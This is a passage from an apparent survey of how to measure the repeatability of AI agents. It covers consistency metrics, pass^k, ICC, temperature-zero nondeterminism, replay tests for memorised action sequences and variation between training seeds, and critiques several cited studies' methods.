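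Tool-sequence similarity, the edit similarity between the tool names called in two runs, averaged 0.87. Argument consistency averaged 0.69. It is calculated by matching two runs call by call and dividing the number of argument values they share by the number of distinct values in either. Yagubyan concludes that agents learn dependable procedures but vary in how they fill in the details.

Argument consistency is also a stricter measure than tool-sequence similarity. Suppose two runs send an email to the same person with the same subject but word the message differently. They share two of four distinct values, so their argument consistency is 0.5, while their tool-sequence similarity is 1. Yagubyan acknowledges that argument consistency also falls to zero at any step where the runs call different tools. Some of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 therefore comes from how the two measures are calculated.

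Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", and 0.72 for the others. An agent can reasonably answer a vague request in several ways, so some of this variation is appropriate.

### Whether consistent agents are more often correct

Yagubyan also scored every trace for correctness. Model-task combinations with high tool-sequence similarity were correct 90.2% of the time, while those with low similarity were correct 61.2% of the time. The correlation between argument consistency and correctness was 0.12, which was not significant. Yagubyan therefore recommends tool-sequence similarity as a sign of reliability that developers can calculate without knowing the right answers.

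However, part of this relationship comes from the scoring rules. A trace counts as correct only if the agent called every required tool. One task is to find Alice's email address and send her a message, and its required tools include one that looks up a contact by name. If seven runs used this tool and three used the general contact search, which can also find Alice, those three would fail the check even if Alice received the message. They would also lower the tool-sequence similarity from 1 to 0.77.

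The relationship is not entirely circular, because an agent that always left out a required tool would have a similarity of 1 and a correctness of 0. At least one of the vague tasks also accepts any use of the required tool, so inconsistent runs can easily pass.

The finding that variation in arguments does no harm has a similar weakness. The rules check arguments with loose patterns, such as whether the message to Alice mentions 3pm, so they would not detect a misleading sentence elsewhere in the message.

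It is also unclear which groups the paper compares. The text gives 90.2% and 61.2% for the upper and lower halves, but a caption gives nearly the same figures for the top and bottom thirds. Either way, the comparison is between combinations of model and task, so it does not show that an individual run is more likely to fail if it departs from the usual sequence. Yagubyan nevertheless recommends flagging such runs.

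Yagubyan found that 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps and suggested that monitoring those steps would catch most variation. But the runs averaged only 1.9 tool calls for easy tasks and 3.0 for hard ones, so they had little room to diverge later. If three-call runs were equally likely to diverge at each step, two-thirds of the divergences would fall in the first two, more than the 60% observed. The lever box has the same problem. Every three-press solution ends with D, so two different solutions must diverge by the second press.

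*GraphACM* further tests both of Yagubyan's measures. Three newer models attempted household tasks (ALFWorld), app-calling tasks (AppWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), with ten runs per task. A task counted as successful if at least half of its runs succeeded. The researchers then calculated the chance that a successful task would have a higher consistency score than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

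| Measure | Average over nine pairings of model and benchmark |
|---|---|
| Agreement in matched states | 0.811 |
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.769 |
| Argument consistency | 0.729 |
| Tool-sequence similarity | 0.674 |
| Exact-match measures | 0.632 |

Here, argument consistency predicts success better than tool-sequence similarity, the reverse of Yagubyan's result. In ALFWorld, 41% to 60% of steps use the command "go to", so most of the information is in the destination. In AppWorld, the models used 173 to 227 different functions, and function names are much more informative. Whether comparing tool names is enough therefore depends on the task.

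The score for agreement in matched states also has a drawback, because it can be low even when two runs are identical. Agent 1's two failed runs in the lever box each consist of ten presses of A, but they score only 0.2. Both runs pass through just two states, and each state counts once per run, so the score is 4/20. An agent that loops will therefore get a low score even if it repeats the same loop in every run. States that only one run reaches count as zero, which penalises wandering. Agents that loop or wander probably fail more often, so some of the score's predictive power may come from detecting these habits rather than inconsistency.

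In WebShop, even this score was weakly related to success, with rank correlations between 0.25 and 0.40, compared with 0.80 to 0.83 in ALFWorld. Agents were highly consistent even on some shopping tasks they never solved. In almost every run, the agent searches, clicks on a product, chooses options and buys, even when it buys the wrong thing.

### The chance of succeeding every time

Two runs can take different routes and both succeed, or take nearly the same route and end differently, so evaluators also measure the repeatability of outcomes. Pass^k, the chance that all of k runs succeed, is one such measure. If an agent succeeded in c of m recorded runs, then

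pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. The formula gives the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Both lever-box agents succeeded in eight of ten runs, which makes 56 of 120 possible groups of three, or 0.47. Cubing the success rate would give 0.51, and on average this shortcut overestimates the true chance.

Evaluators calculate pass^k for each task in a benchmark and average the results. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs. The first always solves the same half of the tasks, so its pass^5 is 0.5, while the second has an even chance on every task and a pass^5 of about 0.03.

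Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested how much outcomes vary between runs. Three coding models each attempted the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified ten times in every combination of two harnesses and two randomness settings, producing 60,000 trajectories.

| Model and harness | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of five (pass@5) | All five (pass^5) |
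|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the share of tasks on which five attempts would have mixed results, which is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1% for Devstral-2. On these tasks, whether a single attempt succeeds depends on luck. Still, the results are far from pure chance. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% all five times.

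Across all configurations, the largest gain from allowing five attempts instead of one was 24.9 percentage points. The paper's introduction calls this figure the gap between the best and worst cases, but that gap is 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview.

Overall success rates varied less between runs than results on individual tasks, because gains on some tasks mostly cancel out losses on others. Across the ten runs of each configuration, the gap between the lowest and highest success rates was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Even an agent with a 50% chance of success on each of 500 independent tasks would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do as well when it repeats the same task.

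The variation also affects comparisons between agents. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement would take about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement would take 36. Developers often report improvements of this size after running a benchmark once.

### The outcome consistency score

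Pass^k mixes repeatability with ability, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly repeatable but has a pass^k of zero. Rabanser and colleagues use a score that treats constant failure and constant success alike. If p is the success rate on a task, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 when the success rate p is either 0 or 1, and it falls to 0 when p is 0.5. Both lever-box agents have a success rate of 0.8, so they score 0.36. The evaluator averages the score over tasks.

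This score is too high when there are few runs. Suppose that an agent has an even chance of success on every task, so that its true score is 0. With five runs, the observed success rate can never be exactly one-half. The nearest results, two or three successes, score 0.04, one or four successes score 0.36, and none or five score 1. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.2. In general, with K runs,

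expected score = true score + (1 − true score) / K

The bias is greatest for the least consistent agents and is zero for perfectly consistent ones, so it makes agents look more similar in consistency than they are. An evaluator can remove it by replacing the average score S with (K × S − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. For example, an average of 0.6 from five runs becomes 0.5.

Rabanser and colleagues used five runs, and their formula does not correct for this bias. Their main finding is that outcome consistency is low in all 15 models. Correcting the bias would only lower the scores, but smaller differences between models are harder to trust.

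Outcome consistency also depends on ability. Some models had higher consistency scores on the harder GAIA questions than on the easier ones, probably because they failed the hard ones every time.

### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose a different measure, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Researchers in psychology and medicine use it to check whether repeated measurements agree. It compares how much results differ between tasks with how much they differ between runs of the same task:

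ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The within-task variance describes how erratic the agent is. The between-task variance depends on how much its success rate varies from task to task, so the ICC can change when only the tasks have changed. Suppose an agent is equally erratic on two sets of tasks, with a within-task variance of 0.04 on each. On the first set, which mixes easy and hard tasks, the between-task variance is 0.16 and the ICC is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8. On the second, where the tasks are of similar difficulty, the between-task variance is 0.01 and the ICC is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

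For example, Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 64 times on each GAIA question, with web search. Level 1 questions need few steps, and Level 3 questions can need many. The within-task variance in the table follows from the published between-task variance and ICC. The last column converts it to Rabanser and colleagues' score, which equals 1 minus four times the within-task variance when each result is either a success or a failure.

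| Model and level | Accuracy | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | ICC | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Level 1 | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.08 | 0.561 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, Level 3 | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.304 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, Level 3 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.09 | 0.629 | 0.62 |

By the ICC, GPT-4o is less consistent on the hard questions than on the easy ones, and GPT-5 is much more consistent than GPT-4o on the hard ones. Both comparisons reverse under outcome consistency. GPT-4o fails nearly all the hard questions nearly every time, so its results vary little from run to run. They also vary little from question to question, which lowers its ICC.

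GPT-5's within-task variance is more than double GPT-4o's, so its results on a given hard question are less predictable, although Mustahsan and colleagues interpret its higher ICC as an improvement in consistency as well as accuracy. The higher ICC means that a single run distinguishes easy questions from hard ones more reliably for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, which is useful to someone designing a benchmark. Within-task variance, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting, is a better measure of whether an agent will behave the same way tomorrow.

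Using few attempts per question also inflates this measure. The ICC estimate for GPT-4o on Level 3 was 0.428 after two attempts and settled near 0.3 only after about 32.

### Why runs differ at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, which should make the policy deterministic but in practice does not. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of the success rate was no smaller at temperature zero than at the recommended settings, and in some cases it was larger. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it, and outcomes still varied.

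One cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps four significant digits rounds 1,000 plus 0.4 back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

A language model adds up a huge number of such terms for every token. Rabanser and colleagues note that the order of addition can change with how many other requests the server is processing and how the chip schedules its work. The effect on a token's score is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks. The model then continues from different text, and the runs can diverge further.

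Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such case, in which two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens while attempting a repair to Django, a web framework. One run then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

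Two runs can differ in wording and still take the same actions, so early divergence in tokens is weaker evidence of inconsistency than early divergence in actions. For DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent harness, the median pair of runs diverged at token 5 at the normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. Both points are very early in trajectories that can run to many thousands of tokens, and many pairs may still have taken the same first action.

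The environment can also cause variation. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, point out that tools can return different results from one run to the next, so an agent may act differently even if the model is deterministic. Web searches are one example. Mustahsan and colleagues add time limits, rate limits and retry rules. An agent that times out when a service is busy may succeed later. None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes. Yagubyan's simulated tools remove variation in the environment, but those runs used a temperature of 1.0, so they cannot separate deliberate randomness from the effects of rounding.

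Setting the temperature to zero can also lower an agent's success rate. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview's fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero, a difference far too large to be chance. Devstral-2's success rate hardly changed.

### When repeatability is useful

Developers need to be able to reproduce a failure to fix it. Repeatability also helps auditors, who can examine one procedure and expect the agent to follow it again. In customer service, repeatability is a matter of fairness. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two, although the request and the policy are the same.

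The kind of repeatability that matters depends on the purpose. The airline's customers care about the outcome, while an auditor may also care about the order of the checks. Identical wording is rarely necessary, and fewer than 5% of the final responses in Yagubyan's study matched exactly, even when the agents had called the same tools. Software tests for such agents should therefore check the tool calls rather than the text.

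An agent's use of resources such as money, time and tool calls can be unpredictable too. Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each resource's use by its mean. They then average these ratios across resources and convert the result to a score between 0 and 1. Scores were noticeably lower on GAIA than on the customer-service tasks, which makes budgeting for open-ended work difficult.

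For other purposes, variety is better. A brainstorming assistant that gave the same ideas every time would not be much use. Retrying also depends on variation. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks with one attempt and 52.9% with five, but the extra attempts only help someone who can recognise the successful one. In the lever box, Agent 2 would still have a solution if lever A jammed, whereas Agent 1 uses only A B D. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of their overall reliability score for creative work.

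Developers can train agents to be more repeatable. Abichandani and colleagues define a measure that takes two runs from the same point, scores the disagreement between their actions at each step, and discounts later steps:

divergence = average of d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …

A separate language-processing model sets d to 0 if two actions mean the same thing, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear. Because the measure compares actions by step number, one extra action early in a run can misalign all the later ones.

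When the researchers used this measure as a training signal, variation between runs fell in seven of eight pairings of model and benchmark, by as much as 50.5%, and progress on the tasks improved in all eight. At least for tool-use tasks like these, greater repeatability does not have to reduce performance.

But an agent can repeat a mistake. Agent 1 fails in the same way both times, and an agent that has memorised a single sequence may be perfectly repeatable until something changes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably at the same rate, because developers can identify those tasks and keep the agent away from them. This works only if someone checks the outcomes, because if an agent issues the same incorrect refund ten times, comparing the runs will not reveal the error.

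## Telling a memorised sequence from a learned response

An agent that acts the same way every time may be responding correctly to what it observes, or it may be playing back a fixed list of actions. If nothing in the environment changes, ordinary runs cannot distinguish between the two.

### Open-loop and closed-loop behaviour

Behaviour is open-loop if the agent plays a fixed list of actions regardless of what it observes along the way, and closed-loop if each action depends on the observations so far. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) writes an open-loop policy as π(aₜ | o₀), where every action depends only on the first observation, o₀.

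Suppose the lever box has lights that show which presses it has registered. One agent follows a fixed list, A B D. Another presses A until the light for A comes on, then B until its light comes on, then D until the door opens. The box is deterministic, so the lights come on in the same order in every run and both agents always press A B D. Both have a return of 1 and perfect repeatability.

Low repeatability also does not show whether an agent has memorised its actions or learned to respond to what it observes. Agent 2's successes could come from a policy that picks one of several fixed action lists at random and then follows it regardless of what it observes.

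### The Brute

This problem became prominent with the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets agents play Atari 2600 games. The original console had no source of randomness, and the software started each game in the same state, so in almost every game the same actions always led to the same result. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe an algorithm called the Brute, which some of them had designed to exploit this. It builds its action sequence as follows:

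1. It plays a game and stores the actions, images and rewards as a path through a tree that starts at the beginning of the game.
2. When the game ends, it works backwards along the path. The value of each action is the reward that followed immediately plus the best value known from that point on. Untried actions count as minus infinity.
3. In the next game, it takes the highest-valued action at each point, with a small chance of a random action instead.
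4. If a random action leads somewhere new, it has no values to guide it and plays at random from there. If the new path earns more, it becomes the path to follow.

The more often the Brute has visited a point, the less likely it is to act randomly there, so its opening moves settle first. If it first succeeded in the lever box with C B D A B D, it would tend to repeat all six presses, because it does not discount rewards and a shorter solution would be worth no more.

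The Brute takes account of images because the histories it stores include them, but it treats two histories as unrelated if they differ in any detail. In a deterministic game, each list of actions produces only one series of images, so the images add no information and the Brute in effect memorises a list of actions.

Machado and colleagues compared it with DQN and with Sarsa(λ), a simpler learning algorithm, which they combined with hand-designed image features. Each algorithm trained for 50 million frames on each of five games. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of training, first in the deterministic version and then with sticky actions, a form of randomness explained below.

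| Game | Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute had the best score in Asterix and Space Invaders and the worst in the other three. It had looked stronger in 2015, when it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games under a different protocol.

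### Sticky actions

With sticky actions, there is a fixed chance on every frame, usually 25%, that the game executes the previous action again instead of the one the agent has just chosen. If ς is this chance and the agent keeps choosing the same new action, the probability that it takes effect k frames late is

(1 − ς) × ςᵏ

(The paper prints this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped.) With ς = 0.25, the action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame. The agents in this experiment held each choice for five frames, so fewer than one in a thousand choices had no effect.

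This small disturbance reduced the Brute's score by between 62% and 100%. A delayed action can produce an image that the Brute has not encountered at that point, so it has no values for choosing its next action. DQN's score fell by at most 11% and rose slightly in two games.

Sarsa(λ) lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, although Machado and colleagues describe the Brute as the only algorithm that suffered substantially. Sarsa(λ) may have relied partly on exact timing, or the games may be harder when the controls lag. We can't tell which from the table, because every algorithm was trained again from the beginning with sticky actions. The scores therefore measure how well each algorithm learns in a less predictable game rather than how well an already trained agent copes with a change.

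A study by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, compared two versions of an algorithm that evolves neural networks. The version that memorised did better in deterministic games, but the version trained with random disturbances did better once the games contained some randomness.

Sticky actions can also lower the scores of agents that are not simply memorising. In *Dopamine*, a software framework for reinforcement learning, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) trained DQN and its successor Rainbow with and without sticky actions. Scores were usually lower with them, though Rainbow's seemed to rise in Space Invaders, and Rainbow outscored DQN either way. In a separate comparison of four algorithms in Seaquest, the best-performing algorithm changed when they replaced each algorithm's published settings with their own. Their settings included sticky actions but also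 changed other things, such as whether losing a life ended an episode, so sticky actions may not be the reason.

### No-op starts and Go-Explore

Another way to discourage memorisation is to make the agent do nothing for a random number of frames at the start of the game. These "no-op" actions change the timing of what follows, so a single memorised list will often fail. But after the start, the game is as deterministic as before. With a delay of 0 to 30 frames, there are only 31 versions of the game, and an algorithm could memorise a sequence for each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under no-op starts, and that the delay makes no difference in Freeway. It would also make no difference in the lever box, where nothing happens until the agent presses something.

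Memorised sequences can still be useful for training. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) presents Go-Explore, an algorithm that begins much like the Brute. It saves promising game states, returns to them directly and explores from there with random actions, keeping the best action sequence it has found for reaching each one. These sequences beat the average human score in all 55 games, but Ecoffet and colleagues describe them as brittle.

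They therefore added a second phase, called robustification. A neural network learns from the recorded sequences while the game includes random disturbances, and they count only its scores with sticky actions as results. This training should also help with no-op starts, since sticky actions and no-op starts both mainly affect timing.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the sequences from the first phase scored 24,758 and the final policies scored 43,791. Scores rose in seven of the eleven games that went through both phases and fell in three, including Gravitar, where they dropped from 13,385 to 7,588. The second phase also improved on the recorded play and could learn from ten recordings per game, so these differences do not measure brittleness.

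### The replay test

To find out whether one particular trained agent has memorised its actions, an evaluator can compare it with a recording of itself:

1. Record the agent's actions in an ordinary run.
2. Replay them with nothing changed, to check that they still lead to the same result.
3. Replay them again with a small perturbation, such as one lost action.
4. Run the live agent with the same perturbation at the same step.

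If the agent only plays the recorded list, steps 3 and 4 are the same experiment. Let R be the success rate of the replays under the perturbation and L that of the live agent. Then L − R estimates how much the agent gains by responding to what it observes. If the agent's behaviour varies between runs, the evaluator should replay many recordings, including failures, and do the same number of live runs.

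The unperturbed replay in step 2 is an essential control. *DSLE* (2026), a learning environment based on the video game Dark Souls, repeated one series of inputs ten times from the same saved state, and the fights had diverged by their twelfth step. A replay in that environment could therefore fail without any perturbation, though for the same reason a memorised list of inputs would also be unreliable in ordinary runs.

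In the lever box, the perturbation could be a press that the box fails to register, with no error message. The table compares a replay of A B D with two live agents. The first is the agent that watches the lights. The second ignores the lights and repeats A B D until the door opens and the run ends.

| Lost press | Replay of A B D | Agent that watches the lights | Agent that loops A B D |
|---|---|---|---|
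| None | Opens | A B D | A B D |
| First | Stays shut | A A B D | A B D A B D |
| Second | Stays shut | A B B D | A B D A B D |
| Third | Stays shut | A B D D | A B D A B D A B D |

Both live agents always open the door within the ten-action limit, so L is 1 and R is 0 for both, even though the looping agent is open-loop. The recording is misleading because it stops when the door opens, omitting what the agent would have done next. Evaluators should therefore compare actions as well as success. The looping agent plays the same list whichever press is lost, while the other agent's presses depend on which light failed to come on.

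### When the test misleads

Some fixed lists still work when perturbed. A A B B D D opens the door even if any single press is lost, because the box ignores immediate repeats. The replay and the live agent would both succeed, so the evaluator would need a stronger perturbation to tell them apart.

A stronger perturbation can make the task harder for any agent. In the video game Q*bert, one wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid. Machado and colleagues prefer sticky actions to random replacement moves partly for this reason. With sticky actions, an agent can stop pressing before it lands near the edge, and the unwanted action will probably have ended by then. Researchers can check whether a perturbation is too strong by testing whether a person or a specially written program can still succeed under it.

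A closed-loop agent may also fail because it has never met the situation the perturbation creates. Its actions would probably change, but not helpfully. If both the replay and the live agent fail, the success rates alone cannot show whether the agent memorised a sequence or responded to the perturbation but recovered poorly.

The test also detects only responses to information the agent receives. Without the lights, an agent that started again each time it noticed the door was still shut would press the same buttons as the looping agent.

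### Tests of current agents

Few researchers seem to have run the whole test on current agents, and the closest examples are in robotics. Most recent studies perturb the live agent without comparing it to a replay.

In LIBERO, the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for small changes in where objects start. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the objects farther. The models OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in over 90% of standard runs, but their success rates fell to zero once the target object was more than 0.2 distance units from its usual place. π0.5 kept succeeding until about 0.4 units. Replaying a recorded demonstration at each distance would have shown how much success is possible without observing the scene.

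The movements are stronger evidence of memorisation than the scores. In a task to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, the robot made nearly the same movement when the bottle was replaced by a can of soup or missing altogether. It also made this movement when the instruction was gibberish, but that is weaker evidence, because a robot could ignore the words and still respond to what it sees. Zhou and colleagues present these similarities as qualitative findings.

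*RageVLA* (2026) reverses the test by giving the policy false object positions without moving the objects. An open-loop agent would move as usual. The RageVLA policy, which was trained on randomly placed objects, changed its behaviour, so it was using the positions it was given. Other models have improved too. A model in *Beyond Which* (2026) scores 98.9% on LIBERO and 62.2% on LIBERO-PRO, although the remaining gap may reflect harder tasks as well as memorisation.

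An agent can respond to one feature of a situation and ignore another. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made objects heavier in 23 LIBERO tasks and signalled the change in the instruction or the image. One mug went from 16.5 to 186.1 grams and appeared full of coffee. Overall, the six models succeeded less often with the heavier objects. Three lifted these objects much as before, and the other three changed their movements in response to the new words or pixels rather than the weight. In LIBERO's training data, an object's weight depends only on its size, so the data contains no examples from which the models could learn that a full mug is heavier. The models may still adjust to an object's position.

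Many robots also alternate between the two kinds of behaviour. According to *PAIR* (2026), the model OpenVLA-OFT plans eight actions at a time and carries them all out before it plans again. If the first action goes wrong, the robot will carry out the other seven before it can respond.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) adapt several parts of the replay test to check whether agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard can recover from errors. They replay successful action sequences several times and keep only those that always succeed. They then replay a sequence up to a chosen point, put the computer into an erroneous state, and give the agent up to ten steps to undo the damage. Finally, they replay the remaining actions to see whether the task still succeeds.

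Without specific instructions to recover, the open-source model EvoCUA-32B restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time on average. This does not show that it had memorised its actions, because an agent that noticed the error and finished the task by another route, without returning to the earlier state, would also fail the test.

Simulated websites could make the full test easy to run. The benchmark in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) has 1,800 tasks on ten deterministic websites, so an unperturbed replay should always work. But an agent that had seen the tasks before could also succeed by repeating a memorised list of clicks, as the Brute did in Atari games.

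Some developers use replay deliberately. *EchoPath* (2026) describes a computer-use agent that stores a successful procedure and replays it when the same task comes up again, because calls to the model are a major source of delay. A perturbation could show whether such an agent detects when its stored procedure no longer works.

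## Whether separate training runs learn the same behaviour

Training an agent twice with the same algorithm on the same task usually produces two different agents, because training depends on random numbers. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so a new seed changes the network's starting values, the order of the data and the agent's exploratory actions. Training repeatability is how similarly the resulting agents behave.

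A fixed seed lets other people reproduce one result exactly, but it does not show what a different seed would produce. *GzDRL* (2026) describes training software for robots in the simulator Gazebo. Five training runs with the same seed produced identical networks at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43 each time. Five runs with different seeds produced no identical networks, and their returns averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27. These figures do not show whether the five agents trained with different seeds behaved differently, because different networks can act alike.

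### Three sources of variation in scores

Chan and colleagues give each of their three sources of variation a measure of dispersion and at least one of tail risk. They measure dispersion with the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and tail risk with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst cases, such as the lowest 5%.

| Source of variation | Dispersion | Tail risk |
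|---|---|---|
| Over time within a training run | IQR of the changes in score within a sliding window | CVaR of the changes between evaluations, and CVaR of the drawdown |
| Between training runs | IQR of the scores, after smoothing each curve | CVaR of the final scores |
| Between runs of a fixed policy | IQR of the scores | CVaR of the scores |

The drawdown is how far the score has fallen below its best value so far. If successive evaluations give 80, 70, 60 and 90, the largest single drop is 10 but the largest drawdown is 20.

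A measure of dispersion can miss failures that a measure of tail risk detects. Suppose that eight of ten trained agents succeed in 90% of their runs and the other two in 10%. The interquartile range (IQR) is zero, because the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 90%. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the worst fifth is 10%, because it averages only the two agents that usually fail.

Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times each on simulated robots. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3 had the best median scores, which were about equal, but SAC was more reliable on every measure during training. Both were relatively unreliable when the researchers ran the finished policies repeatedly.

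These measures all take scores as input, so they cannot distinguish lever-box agents that open the door in different ways. They also would not detect an agent's switch from A B D to B C D halfway through training, because its learning curve would stay flat.

### Changes of policy at a constant score

Such changes are common in some algorithms. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much an agent's policy changes with each update of its network. For a given state, the change is the amount of probability that moves from one action to another:

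W = ½ × Σ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|, summed over all actions a

If the agent always takes the action it values most, W is 1 in states where its choice changes and 0 elsewhere, so the average of W over states is the share of states where its choice changes.

In a typical training run of DQN on an Atari game, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. When Schaul and colleagues asked over 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states late in training, when the score had stopped changing.

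A 5% change in W may be hard to see in play, since the measure counts a switch between two almost equally good actions the same as a switch to a terrible one. Near-ties seem to contribute to churn, which fell substantially under an algorithm that widens the gap in value between the best action and the rest. But even harmless changes make it harder to compare seeds. If two neighbouring checkpoints of one agent differ in 5% of states, a 5% difference between two agents is weak evidence that they learned different things.

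### The spread of one policy's returns and behaviour

A fixed policy can also vary from run to run if its environment is noisy. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, measure this variation with the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = median of |Rᵢ − median(R)|

where Rᵢ is the return of run i. Half of the runs have returns within one MAD of the median.

Flageat and colleagues used four algorithms to train policies for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with ten seeds per algorithm, and ran each finished policy 256 times. SAC and TD3 learn to predict the value of actions. Evolution strategies (ES) makes random changes to the network's parameters and moves towards those that score well. R-ES does the same but also rewards a small spread of returns. The table gives averages across seeds, first with only random starting positions and then with noise in the robot's actions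 as well. The standard deviations are approximate, derived from combined scores in the paper.

| Algorithm | Mean return | MAD | Standard deviation | Mean return, noisy actions | MAD, noisy actions | Standard deviation, noisy actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 770 | 6,752 | 119.22 | 1,610 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 800 | 5,003 | 107.94 | 740 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 50 | 4,349 | 0.87 | 180 |
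| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 20 | 4,790 | 0.55 | 60 |

On Ant, the two evolutionary methods had the most repeatable returns, and SAC had the highest returns. This pattern held only partly on a second robot, HalfCheetah, where ordinary ES had a higher MAD than TD3 under four of the five kinds of noise.

The MAD can hide serious failures. With random starts, half of SAC's runs were within 1.70 points of the median, but the standard deviation was several hundred times larger, so some runs must have gone much worse. Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because it resists outliers, but outliers may be what a user fears. Their introductory example is a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. If the superb breakfasts all earned the same return, this robot's MAD would be zero, whereas a tail-risk measure would detect the burnt eggs.

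To compare behaviour across runs, Flageat and colleagues describe each run by the share of time each of the robot's feet touches the ground. They calculate the distance between every pair of runs and take the MAD of these distances. On Ant, the algorithms ranked much as they had for returns.

This behavioural MAD measures how much the distances vary, not how large they are. Suppose a lever-box agent uses A B D, B C D and C A D equally often. Any two of these solutions are the same edit distance apart, and about two-thirds of the pairs of runs use different solutions, so most of the distances equal the median. The behavioural MAD is then zero, as it would be for an agent that always used the same solution. The median distance would distinguish the two agents.

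Flageat and colleagues found that ES was much less repeatable in behaviour on HalfCheetah than on Ant, and they suggest that descriptors are more sensitive to noise than returns are. When they described each run by the full sequence of states it passed through, both evolutionary methods looked less repeatable than they had with foot contact, but the researchers consider distances between such long lists of numbers less representative.

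The study measures how steady each of the ten seeds' policies is and averages the results, but it never compares one policy's behaviour with another's.

### Comparing agents from different seeds

To find out whether training runs learned different behaviour, an analyst has to compare how often runs match between agents with how often they match within each agent. Suppose one algorithm produced the two lever-box agents from different seeds. Agent 1's successful runs always match each other, and Agent 2's match in 18% of pairs, so the average within agents is 59%. A success by Agent 1 matches a success by Agent 2 in 24 of 64 pairs, or 37.5%. Only the drop from 59% to 37.5% reflects a difference between the agents.

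*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) runs this kind of check on a low-cost robot arm that learned from human demonstrations. The researchers tested some trained policies twice on the same ten placements, then checked whether the differences between seeds were larger than the variation between repeat tests could explain. Four seeds of the ACT method differed no more than expected by chance. With SmolVLA, seeds differed in whether the arm started moving at all.

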